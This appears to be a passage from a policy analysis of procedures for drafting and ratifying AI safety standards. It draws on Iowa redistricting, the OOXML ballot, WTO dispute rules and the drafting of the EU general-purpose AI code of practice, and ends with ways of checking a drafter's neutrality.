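The conclusion changes if the ratifier hears from two experts who lean in opposite directions. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, found that open amendment can then be fully efficient, meaning the ratifier can get the full benefit of what the experts know, while an accept-or-reject vote always loses some of that benefit. When the experts lean the same way, no rule is fully efficient, but the accept-or-reject vote does better than open amendment.

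Suppose one expert wants 0.1 more testing than the ratifier and the other wants 0.1 less. If the need is 0.5 and the first expert claims 0.6, the exaggeration hurts the second, who then has a reason to expose it. The ratifier can use each expert to check the other, but only if it can act on what it hears. In a vote on a fixed text, it may learn that the need is 0.5 and still have to choose between 0.6 and nothing.

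This suggests that the ratification rule should depend on who drafts the standard. Restricting amendments makes most sense for a single drafter, or for a commission whose members all lean the same way. A commission with opposed members, such as developers and consumer groups, suits a ratifier who can amend, but the commission would also have to show the ratifier where its members disagreed. A consensus procedure encourages members to settle their differences and submit a single text, which hides some of the information the ratifier could have used.

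Krishna and Morgan's result shows what is possible, but real ratifiers may fall well short of it. The experts have to know the same facts, and the ratifier has to draw subtle conclusions from how they contradict each other. Two experts could also make a private deal.

### Majorities clause by clause

Open amendment and amendment-only ratification have another weakness, which is that members vote on the clauses separately. Suppose the committee of Ana, Ben and Carla considers three amendments to a draft:

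- No developer may release an untested model.
- Only accredited evaluators may test models.
- Accreditation begins in 2029.

Ana supports the first two amendments and wants accreditation to begin at once. Ben supports the first and third, and would let anyone run the tests until 2029. Carla supports the second and third, and would make testing optional until 2029. Each amendment passes by two votes to one. Together they ban all new models until 2029, which none of the three voters wanted.

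Under open amendment, the committee can reject the amended text in a final vote, but it then loses the rest of the draft too. Amendment-only ratification has no final vote, so the ban would take effect. An accept-or-reject vote avoids the problem because nobody can change a clause. However, a commission that settles its draft by voting on one clause at a time can make the same mistake earlier.

A body that uses amendment-only ratification can protect itself with a final vote between the amended text and the original draft. One of the two takes effect either way, so the body still can't refuse both. It can also send the amended text back to the drafter to remove contradictions, but this gives her back some of her power, since she has to decide which of the three majorities to overrule.

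### Iowa's three plans

Iowa has combined two of these rules since 1980 to redraw its electoral districts. Civil servants at the nonpartisan Legislative Services Agency draw the maps, and the legislature votes on them. The Iowa Legislature's *Timetable for preparation of plan* allows only "purely corrective" amendments to the first plan. If the legislature rejects that plan, either chamber can pass a resolution giving its reasons, and the agency has 35 days to draw a second plan, which must follow those reasons as far as the legal criteria for districts allow. The same limit on amendments applies to the second plan, but legislators can amend the third like any other bill.

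The legislature enacted the first plan in 1991 and 2011, the second in 2001 and 2021, and the third in 1981. Even in 1981, it did not change the agency's plan, according to Iowa Public Radio (2021). Justin Levitt, a law professor who keeps a state-by-state guide to redistricting, notes that the legislature has never used its power to substitute its own plan.

That power may still have had an effect, because the third stage can restrain a drafter without anyone using it. In the seven-voter example, suppose everyone expects amendments to the third plan to end at 5. The member at 5 then has no reason to accept 8 in either of the first two rounds, so the drafter does best to write 5 from the start. The third stage also prevents a deadlock in which a ratifier keeps refusing texts that it isn't allowed to change.

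The same stage gives a majority party a reason to reject two fair plans so that it can rewrite the third. In October 2021, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the governorship, the state Senate rejected the first plan. Republicans cited problems with compactness and contiguity. KIWA Radio reported that the Senate's Democratic leader suspected they were aiming for the third plan. The Republican leader would not say whether his party would amend that plan. Three weeks later the legislature approved the second plan.

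Nobody can be sure why the majority stopped there. Voters would have noticed an obvious attempt to get to the third plan, and time was short. If the legislature misses the constitutional deadline for its own districts, the state supreme court draws them, and a party that wants a favourable map may not want to risk that. There is no such provision for congressional districts.

Five rounds of redistricting are too few to prove that the procedure works, and the legislature could repeal it at any time. Maps are also easier to judge than safety standards. Iowa's criteria limit how far districts can differ in population and forbid the agency to use political data or incumbents' addresses. A legislator who says a district is too large can point to a number, but a claim that a testing clause is too weak is much harder to settle. Still, a standards body could copy the sequence without the criteria.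 Two votes on the whole, with written reasons after each refusal, would let the drafter correct her text before others rewrote it.

### Office Open XML

ISO and IEC's handling of Office Open XML, Microsoft's format for documents and spreadsheets, shows how a lack of time can limit a right to amend. Microsoft took the format to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as a standard in December 2006 and submitted it to ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. The committee used a "fast track" that skips most of the usual drafting stages and starts with a vote on a finished text, which in this case was more than 6,000 pages long.

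The draft failed in September 2007. Only 53% of participating members supported it, short of the required two-thirds, and 74% of all votes were in favour, one point below the minimum. ISO (2008) counted 3,500 comments, which covered just over 1,000 separate issues after duplicates were removed. Ecma, which had submitted the draft, proposed a response to each issue. Delegates from 32 countries met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle them. At eight hours a day, they would have had a little over two minutes per response.

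The delegates discussed fewer than 70 of the 1,027 responses individually. By Wednesday they could see they wouldn't finish, so they agreed to decide the rest, about 900, by written ballot. Each delegation could vote on any response separately and choose a default vote for all the others. *Showdown in Geneva*, by Andy Updegrove, a lawyer who opposed the standard, reports that 6 delegations chose approval as their default, 4 chose rejection, 18 abstained and 4 refused to vote. Abstentions didn't count, so a six-to-four majority in the default vote helped approve nearly all the responses. Among participating members alone, the default vote was tied four to four.

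Microsoft's *The Open XML Ballot Resolution Meeting (BRM) Was An Unqualified Success* took the opposite view of the week. The meeting's convenor also said that Updegrove's article was inaccurate about the subject of the vote and the rules. The default votes don't show how many responses each delegation had voted on separately, so they make it look as if the delegates decided less for themselves than they did.

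Still, Updegrove observes that few, if any, of the responses that delegates discussed individually passed without changes. The head of the US delegation told him that in his own area of expertise, accepting the responses unamended would have been worse than rejecting them. Delegates had presumably chosen the most troublesome responses to discuss, so the rest probably needed fewer corrections, but it is unlikely that 900 of them needed none.

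National bodies had 30 days after the meeting to change their votes, and enough did so for the standard to pass. Support among participating members rose to 75%, and only 14% of all votes were negative. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces South Africa's complaint that the ballot had made national bodies write "a blank cheque" to the people who drafted the text. The heads of ISO and IEC replied that the delegates had approved the ballot procedure themselves, by 29 votes to none with two abstentions, and had discussed every issue that a national body raised as a priority. They recommended that the appeals go no further. The appeals failed, and ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2008.

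The defence is right about the rules, but it doesn't answer the complaint about substance. The delegates had a full right to amend on Monday, but by Friday they had let most of the drafter's own answers through without discussing them. They could still refuse the whole text, as they had in 2007, so this was less extreme than amendment-only ratification. But they had to decide without seeing a complete revised text. The heads of ISO and IEC called that complaint "correct but irrelevant", because members were voting on the original draft together with the agreed changes. Even so, nobody could read the result from beginning to end and check for contradictions between clauses before the final vote.

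A long draft increases the drafter's power under any rule that allows amendments, because the ratifier only has time to consider some of them. JTC 21's group on risk management had a smaller version of the same problem, with more than 400 requests for reconsideration. A ratifier can protect itself by limiting the length of the draft or by extending the meeting when there are many comments. It could also treat a clause as undecided if members have challenged it but not discussed it, and leave it out of the first edition.

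### Adoption unless everyone objects

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has gone further than any of these bodies in making a text take effect by default. When one country complains about another's trade measures, a panel of experts writes a report on who is right. Before the WTO existed, the members had to adopt such a report by consensus, so a country that lost could block it. Since 1995, members have adopted a report unless there is a consensus against it (Palmeter and Mavroidis 2012, *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*). A report is rejected only if the country that won also objects, which it has no reason to do.

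This resembles the last row of the amendment-only column in the seven-voter example, where the ratifier needs unanimity to change anything. The drafter is even freer at the WTO, because members can't amend a panel report at all. METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists the few other decisions that follow this "negative consensus" rule, including setting up a panel and authorising retaliation. Most other decisions of the WTO's dispute body need ordinary consensus.

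One of those other decisions, the appointment of appeal judges, brought the deadlock back. A country that loses before a panel can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, whose judges are appointed by ordinary consensus among members. The United States has refused to let the selection begin, and since 11 December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear a case. A country that dislikes a ruling can still appeal, and the ruling then goes no further. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) cites a count by the WTO's legal director of 25 such "appeals into the void", four of them in the past year.

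The United States did this itself after a panel ruled against subsidies in its Inflation Reduction Act on 30 January 2026 (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). On 25 September it blocked the selection of WTO Appellate Body judges for the 100th time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

The default rule still works, and many countries have chosen not to appeal so that rulings against them or their opponents can take effect. But although members could no longer veto the text, they could still veto appointments. An AI standards body that adopted drafts by default would have to consider who appoints the drafter, who pays her and who hears complaints about her work. If any of those decisions needed everyone's agreement, a determined member could stop the process by withholding it.

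The WTO has also used the opposite default, under which an agreement lapses unless members renew it by consensus. In 1998 its members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. They had to renew the agreement periodically, and it lapsed on 30 March 2026 after ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to agree. The United States and the EU had wanted to make it permanent, while developing countries worried about losing revenue. By May, 60 of the 166 members had accepted a separate agreement banning these duties among themselves. Under the rule for panel reports, the original agreement would have continued unless every member wanted it to end. If an AI safety standard expired unless everybody renewed it, a single member could block its renewal just as easily.

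### Line-by-line approval, and none at all

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses something close to the strictest form of open amendment. Scientists write a long assessment of the evidence and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then have to reach consensus on each line of the summary. The scientists attend and can object to wording that the assessment doesn't support. Delegates accept the long assessment as a whole, without line-by-line negotiation.

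If delegates can't agree on a sentence, it is dropped, so anyone who prefers silence can hold out for it. After the IPCC's approval meeting in April 2014, the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He wrote that they would approve only wording that made no government uncomfortable. The process is also slow. In March 2023 the approval meeting for the IPCC's latest synthesis report finished two days late, although the summary was only a few dozen pages long.

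The International AI Safety Report assesses the risks of general-purpose AI much as the IPCC assesses climate change, but governments don't approve its wording. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. A panel nominated by some 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what the report says. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between. An IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years. Much of that time goes to research and writing, so the approval meetings explain only a small part of the difference in speed.

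Because the AI report is independent, a government that dislikes one of its findings can point out that it never agreed to it. A government that has approved a sentence in an IPCC summary can't easily dispute that sentence in later negotiations. The lack of government approval is a bigger drawback for a standard, which has little authority until a ratifier adopts it, than for an assessment of the evidence, which readers can use without anyone's approval.

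A standards body could allow amendments to some documents but not others. Independent experts could report how well a given test detects a dangerous capability, and ratifiers would have no power to edit those findings. The ratifiers would then decide how strict a requirement to base on that test, with a full right to amend the draft. They would know more about the need for testing before they saw the draft, which would weaken Gilligan and Krehbiel's reason for giving up that right.

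## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also came from a small group of independent experts, but unlike the International AI Safety Report, it needed official approval. It covers models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of these models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to public health or security, for example. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the code describes them in more detail.

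The procedure had four steps:

1. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, appointed independent experts to write the text.
2. About a thousand participants commented on the drafts.
3. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged whether the finished text was adequate.
4. Each provider decided for itself whether to sign.

### Thirteen drafters

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) went out on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. It planned four working groups, each with a chair and, if needed, vice-chairs:

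- transparency and copyright;
- identifying and assessing systemic risks, including model evaluation;
- technical measures to reduce those risks;
- risk management and governance inside the companies.

The Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs from academics and other experts who had volunteered. One was Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The selection criteria were expertise, ability to do the job, and independence. Candidates could not have financial or other interests that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any direct or indirect interest in the code. The Office said only that it "might" publish those declarations. It didn't pay the chairs, so candidates needed an employer or savings to support them through months of intensive work. Most worked at universities or think tanks, and a majority were at institutions outside the EU.

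Under the call, participants were to look for common ground, but the chairs didn't need anyone's agreement and could keep a clause that most participants disliked. That made them more like a single drafter than a commission. However, the Office dropped its plan for one chair to coordinate the whole text, so nobody had the final say over all of it. The groups' sections came to differ in style as well as substance. Two law professors wrote the copyright rules in dense legal language, while the safety rules included drawings and a glossary.

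### Three drafts and a final text

| Version | Date | Written comments beforehand | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 427, in an opening consultation | 36 pages, with many open questions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 354 | 66 pages, with commitments and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 336 | Four documents, three of them on separate subjects |
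| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Comments until 30 March, then further meetings | Three separately authored chapters |

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives these comment counts. Under the Office's plan, participants had two weeks to comment on a draft. That left the chairs three weeks before the second draft appeared to work through about 17 submissions a day while nearly doubling the length of the text. They had more time before the third draft.

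### The fallback in Article 56

Article 56 of the EU AI Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If it could not be finished by 2 August, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could instead write common rules that every provider would have to follow. The chairs finished the code ten weeks after the May deadline, with no legal consequence, and about three weeks before the August deadline.

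The reversion point here was the common rules the Commission would write if the code failed, which were harder to predict than Oregon's reversion point, last year's school budget. The AI Office's call said in one place that the Commission "may" write these rules and in another that it "will", and nobody knew how strict they would be. Suppose the code is at 6 on the ten-point scale, and the Commission's rules would be at either 9 or 4. A company that prefers 3 would accept the code if it thought the chance of the strict rules was above 40%, while a consumer group that prefers 9 would accept it if it thought the chance was below 40%. If they agree on the odds, one of them will usually want the code to fail. Both will support it if each thinks the rules it dislikes are likely enough, for example if the company puts the chance of strict rules at 60% and the consumer group puts it at 20%.

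Both sides had grounds for such fears. Companies could expect the Commission to write rules with less help from them. Campaigners could see that the Commission was under pressure to be lenient. Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. In early July dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, and the Commission refused. If it had agreed, the companies would have had much less reason to accept a code that month.

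*Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, written at the Washington think tank CSIS after the second draft, treats the fallback as a sign of how fragile the bargain was. Industry made up only about a fifth of the participants, but its members had power because they could refuse to sign, and adding more academics would not have changed that. CSIS warned that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy.

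### How two commitments changed

One of the most disputed commitments concerned outside evaluators. A company that tests its own model has a reason to stop looking for problems once the results are good, so many safety researchers want someone else to test it as well. Industry representatives objected that compulsory outside assessment would be too burdensome, unfeasible, and beyond what the Act required.

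CSIS reports that the second draft limited outside assessment before release to a residual set of cases defined by a decision tree, and made clear that such an assessment would not amount to official pre-approval. CSIS calls this probably the draft's most notable change in industry's favour. Groups concerned with catastrophic risks from AI still wanted the assessments to be compulsory, and CSIS reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did too.

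The third draft moved back toward outside assessment, requiring it before release unless the provider could show that the model was safe enough. Under a similar rule in the final text, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is no riskier than another that has already been through the process. The other is for a provider that has searched early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. That provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

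The second exception depends partly on the company, since evaluators are less likely to apply if the pay is low or the access is poor. Even so, the final rule is closer to what the safety groups wanted than the December draft was. It isn't clear who persuaded the chairs to change it back. The safety groups had asked for this, but that doesn't prove they influenced the decision, and the chairs signed declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

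A smaller commitment set how often a provider must review its safety framework, which is its plan for managing severe risks. CSIS notes that the first draft required a review every year and the second every six months, although the Act set no interval. CSIS recommended simplifying such internal timelines and making clear that missing one would not lead to a fine. In a concession to industry, the final text returned to the 12 months that the chairs had first proposed, or sooner if the provider has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate.

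### Access and the hired consultants

Providers could meet the chairs in dedicated workshops, while most other participants had only large online meetings and written comments. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports their finding that other participants were often limited to reacting with emojis on an online platform.

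The AI Office had explained in advance that it was holding the workshops because providers were the code's main addressees, and that all participants would be able to read the minutes. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* repeated the promise about minutes. Article 56 also distinguishes providers from others, since the AI Office may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while others "may support the process".

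These are good reasons for hearing from providers, who know most about how their models work, but they don't explain why others had so little chance to respond to what providers said. Minutes help them do so only if published while there is still a draft to comment on. The third draft was the last public one, and the chairs kept revising the text for nearly four months afterward. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access just as the process was ending.

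The evidence that this access changed the text is weaker than the evidence that it existed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", but that shows only what Meta wanted, and Meta later refused to sign. The clause on outside evaluators became stricter after the second draft. But IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said providers had "obtained important concessions" and now had no excuse not to uphold the code.

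The second complaint was about the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the same two groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman because they believed the firms had conflicts of interest. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said they had raised their concerns with the Commission and received no response. The AI Office's call had described the contractors' work as logistical and administrative, but included "consolidating inputs" among the examples.

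Consolidating hundreds of submissions requires judgment. If 40 people object to a clause for different reasons, a summary might list one objection or several, and a busy chair may read only the summary. The Office required the unpaid chairs to be independent, and a similar requirement would have made sense for the firms that sorted the comments. The complaint doesn't show that any firm distorted a summary. Outsiders could have checked for distortion if the Office had published both the submissions and the summaries.

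### Approval without amendment

The Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. They could only accept or reject it. A member of the European Parliament later complained that the code seemed to excuse providers, in some circumstances, from keeping information on energy use that the Act required. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026).

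The Commission's reply describes the final step accurately but leaves out the Commission's earlier influence. Its AI Office appointed the chairs, ran the consultations and gave legal advice throughout the drafting. The Office also wrote the template for the public summary of training data itself, although Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the issues for a code. All providers have to fill in the template, even if they refuse to sign the code. A ratifier that helps run the drafting has less need for a right to amend, but outsiders then find it harder to tell who was responsible for a clause.

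The Act originally also let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission didn't use this power for this code, and lawmakers removed it in 2026. The amending text (Council of the EU, 2026) explains that formal approval isn't strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now makes the assessment itself, after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

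### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, without explaining the lower number. Anthropic is on the list, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as it had said it would (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It objected to the copyright rules in particular. Because it didn't sign the other two chapters, it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The Act doesn't clearly provide for partial signature, but the Commission accepted it. Splitting the code into three chapters made this easier.

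Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports that Meta did so even after the Commission had said that companies could opt out of individual chapters.

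At ISO or CEN, enough opponents can block a text for everyone. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code did not block it for other companies, but it did free Meta from the code's commitments, whereas the minority in an ISO or CEN vote has to accept the result as the published standard. Meta still has to obey the AI Act and may face more requests for information than a signatory.

The seven-voter example illustrates the drafters' problem. Suppose the voters are companies with ideal points from 2 to 8, and each dislikes the extra paperwork and scrutiny that come with refusing to sign as much as a text three steps from its ideal. All seven sign a text at 5, six sign at 6, five at 7, four at 8 and three at 9. In the accept-or-reject vote with a reversion point of 2, the four companies that sign at 8 would pass that text as the standard for all seven, whereas with individual signatures it covers only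 those four.

A drafter who wants wide coverage therefore has to be less strict than one who only needs a majority. If the company at 2 has the most widely used model, she may write 5 to keep that company, which gives it much influence without a veto. She can be stricter if refusing to sign becomes more unpleasant. If refusing were as unpleasant as accepting a text four steps from a company's own position, all seven would sign at 6. How closely the Commission examines companies that don't sign therefore affects how strict a code its drafters can write.

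The chairs seem to have judged fairly well what developers would accept, since most leading Western developers signed within three weeks. The developers had probably made their limits known before the text was final. It is harder to tell how much the chairs gave up to get the signatures, because nobody knows which companies would have refused a stricter text.

### Speed compared with JTC 21

The code took just over a year from the call for participants to the finding of adequacy, while JTC 21's quality management standard, EN 18286, took 41 months. But JTC 21 began work before the Act's final text appeared in July 2024, so counting from that date gives a fairer comparison.

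| Stage | Code of practice | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| From the Act's final text to a finished draft | 12 months | 15 months |
| From a finished draft to legal effect | 3 weeks | 12 months |

On this count the code's drafters were only about three months faster. Most of the lead came after drafting, because the code needed no public enquiry, no vote by national bodies and no citation in the Official Journal. Its consultations had taken place during the drafting. However, EN 18286 is a favourable example for JTC 21, because its working group had more than a year's head start and an established kind of standard to build on. The committee's harder drafts were still unfinished in late 2026, whereas the code's chairs, who also had a difficult subject, had finished theirs.

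The code's drafters had an easier task than JTC 21 in other ways. The safety chapter applies to a small number of large companies, whereas JTC 21's standards have to work for a hospital supplier as well as a recruitment firm. The code could also be less specific. CSIS notes that the second draft described its commitments on reducing risk as "outcome-based", which let providers choose their own measures. A harmonised standard has to be more exact because, unlike the code, it carries a presumption of conformity.

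The code is evidence that a few drafters can finish a text on time when a thousand people disagree about it. It is weaker evidence that JTC 21 would have finished its standards by now with the same method, because those standards need more detail and have a stronger legal effect.

### The code on AI-generated content

The Commission used largely the same method for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, with independent experts writing successive drafts for participants to comment on. Work began in November 2025, and the Commission invited signatures on 10 June 2026 in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The Act's duty to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form began on 2 August, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of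 the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

Companies had more than seven weeks between this code's opening for signature and the first duties, compared with about three for the earlier code. The method again produced a text in under a year, though on a narrower subject. It is not yet clear how many companies have signed.

Wide uptake will be harder to achieve. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the code is open to organisations that use generative AI as well as those that build it. A newspaper or an advertising agency that publishes a deepfake must disclose it, and the chairs could not invite every such business to a workshop. Twenty-one signatures covered much of the market for advanced models, but the same number would cover very little of this wider market. As a fallback, the Commission can set common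 rules if it finds the code inadequate, but not merely because few companies sign.

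## How a drafter's neutrality can be checked

When the AI Office chose the chairs of the EU's code of practice, it looked for people with no financial interest in the result. The campaign groups that criticised the process mostly complained that companies had more chances than others to influence the text. The office and its critics could both have been right about neutrality, because financially independent chairs can still hear more from one side than the other. It helps to know whether a check is meant to establish financial independence or equal access before choosing it.

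### Four meanings of neutrality

People use the word in at least four ways:

- *Disinterest*: the drafter neither gains nor loses from what the text says.
- *Balance*: the drafters have stakes, but the stakes offset one another.
- *Unsteered selection*: nobody could control who became the drafter.
- *Even-handedness*: the text gives no party an advantage that the purpose of the standard doesn't require.

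The EU set up one body of each of the first two kinds to advise on enforcing the AI Act. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts will deal with advanced models. An Advisory Forum, which also covers standards, draws its members from industry, civil society and universities. Company employees would be out of place on the panel, but the forum needs some to be balanced.

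Any of the four conditions can hold while another fails. A retired professor with no shares and no clients is disinterested, but she may write a testing standard that makes it impossible to release a model's parameters to the public because she believes nobody should ever do so. A lottery among five volunteers is unsteered, but it will still select a developer's employee if all five work for developers. A developer's employee can write an even-handed clause, perhaps because she knows that the ratifier would refuse anything else.

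A committee can also look balanced when it isn't. Suppose it has four members from developers, four from their business customers and four who represent the public. Two of the public's representatives are self-employed consultants who haven't disclosed that their main client is a developer, so developers effectively have six members instead of four.

Even-handedness matters most to the people who have to follow a standard, and it is the hardest to check. A rule that requires 10,000 test tasks before every release costs a large developer little but might put a small one out of business. The rule is unfair if 1,000 tasks would find the same dangers and justified if they wouldn't, but nobody can tell which is true by reading the clause. Most checks therefore examine the drafter, or how she got the job, as indirect evidence of whether the text is even-handed.

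### Declarations of interest

The simplest check is to ask drafters what they stand to gain and publish the answers. Asking only for an employer can miss a conflict of interest, because a consultant can truthfully name her own one-person firm. Under the rules of the engineers' association IEEE, a participant is affiliated with anyone who has paid for or otherwise sponsored her participation, directly or indirectly, so a consultant must name the client sponsoring her.

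Even IEEE's question misses some conflicts of interest. A consultant may pay her own way to a meeting and still depend on a developer for most of her income. A university researcher may hold shares in a company, expect a job there, or have invented the test that the draft would make compulsory. A form can include questions about each of these, but a longer form takes more effort to fill in and requires people to disclose more about their private lives, which will deter some volunteers.

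A declaration of interests doesn't prove that the drafter disclosed everything. Its value comes from publication, because a competitor or journalist may know about an interest that the drafter left out. The AI Office didn't promise to publish the declarations from the EU code's chairs, and outsiders can't check unpublished ones.

Disclosure also does not settle what to do about an interest that everyone already knows about. The European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI, an unpaid post in which he will write a report on AI in industry alone. Campaigners want the Commission to revoke the appointment, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair's appointment as AI envoy*, which follows a report by Politico. The European Ombudsman is investigating a complaint from four civil society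 organisations, according to its *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), and has made no finding so far.

The Commission has answered that the envoy's report will be public and open to scrutiny. That lets readers judge whether his recommendations are even-handed, but the complaint is that he isn't disinterested. Readers can't compare his recommendations with what someone with no connection to Siemens would have recommended. The Commission also refused to give members of the European Parliament some documents about the appointment, so outsiders can't easily judge how it weighed the conflict of interest.

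### Caps on any one interest

A committee can limit the share of seats that any one interest holds. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, has long held that no interest category should have more than a third of the members on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee. Developers may propose a different formula to ANSI. A committee that does not meet its limits must look for more members from the missing groups.

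The one-third limit works well with a two-thirds voting rule. In a committee of 12, a text needs eight votes, so five members can block it. A category with four seats can neither pass nor block a text by itself. If developers have two more votes through the consultants in the earlier example, they have six and can block any text. The limit therefore depends on members honestly declaring which category they belong to.

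A committee's balance also depends on who defines its categories. Large and small AI developers disagree about many things, so a committee might reasonably count them separately. If each category can hold up to four of the 12 seats, the two groups could together hold eight, enough to pass any text that suited AI developers in general. The rule also allows the committee to count them as one category, which would limit all developers to four seats.

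Counting seats doesn't show how much influence each group has. A company can assign three people to a standard full time, while a consumer group's only expert may attend every second meeting and read the drafts in the evening. ANSI prohibits *dominance*, which covers superior leverage and leadership as well as numbers, but it requires a test for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing. A group that can't spare anyone to follow the work is unlikely to notice grounds for a complaint.

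### IEEE 802.20

IEEE learned how much undisclosed clients matter from its 802.20 working group, which was writing a standard for mobile broadband in fast-moving vehicles. In January 2006 the group chose a design that came mainly from the chip maker Qualcomm. Competitors complained, and in June IEEE's Standards Board suspended the group for nearly four months, citing a lack of transparency, possible dominance and other irregularities. The trade press reported that the group's chair had consulted for Qualcomm without many members knowing.

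Members of the group voted as individuals and earned their votes by attending meetings. That rule assumes that each engineer uses her own judgment, but it also lets a company gain votes by paying for more people to attend. Suppose a group has 60 voters and needs 75% to adopt a design, so 16 can block it. A company with ten voting employees appears unable to block the design, but if it also pays 15 of the voting consultants, it has 25 votes, which is enough to block it.

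IEEE replaced the group's officers with people who had no stake in the dispute, and let only parent committee members without a conflict of interest supervise the group. In 2007 it gave each organisation a single vote, so sending extra consultants no longer added votes. The group finished its standard in 2008, but few operators used it.

The complaints had substance, but the companies making them had a stake in the result. Intel, for example, was backing a competing technology and stood to gain from any delay to 802.20. Interested parties are often the only ones who watch a committee closely enough to find a hidden affiliation, so a standards body shouldn't dismiss a complaint because it comes from a rival. It also shouldn't automatically give the rival what it wants. Suspending the project briefly and then appointing new officers met both aims better than cancelling it would have.

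Asking everyone to name their sponsors, one of IEEE's remedies, works only if people answer truthfully. Another, allowing one vote per organisation, works even if some people don't, provided that IEEE can tell which organisation each person belongs to and that a company can't create several organisations.

### Letting the parties choose

The parties can choose a drafter whom each of them is willing to accept, instead of proving that the drafter is neutral. Arbitration bodies often choose arbitrators this way, using a *strike-and-rank list*. Both sides get the same list of names, strike out some and rank the rest. The arbitrator is the remaining person with the best combined ranking.

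Suppose developers and consumer groups are choosing a drafter from five candidates, and each side strikes two names and ranks the other three. Geoffroy de Clippel, Kfir Eliaz and Brian Knight showed in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014) that this method gives the parties reasons to misstate their preferences.

| Preference | Developers | Consumer groups |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B |
| Second | B | A |
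| Third | C | C |
| Fourth | D | D |
| Worst | E | E |

If both sides are honest, they strike D and E. A and B then tie, and a coin toss decides between them. The developers can do better by striking B, whom they like, instead of D. A then wins. The consumer groups can likewise strike A. If both sides do this, A and B are both eliminated and C gets the job, although everyone involved would have preferred either A or B.

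De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight propose *shortlisting* as an alternative. One side names three of the five candidates, and the other picks one of them. If the developers go first, they can name A, C and D, and the consumer groups will pick A. If the consumer groups go first, they can get B in the same way. Going first is an advantage here, so the sides might toss a coin to decide who does, but neither order produces C.

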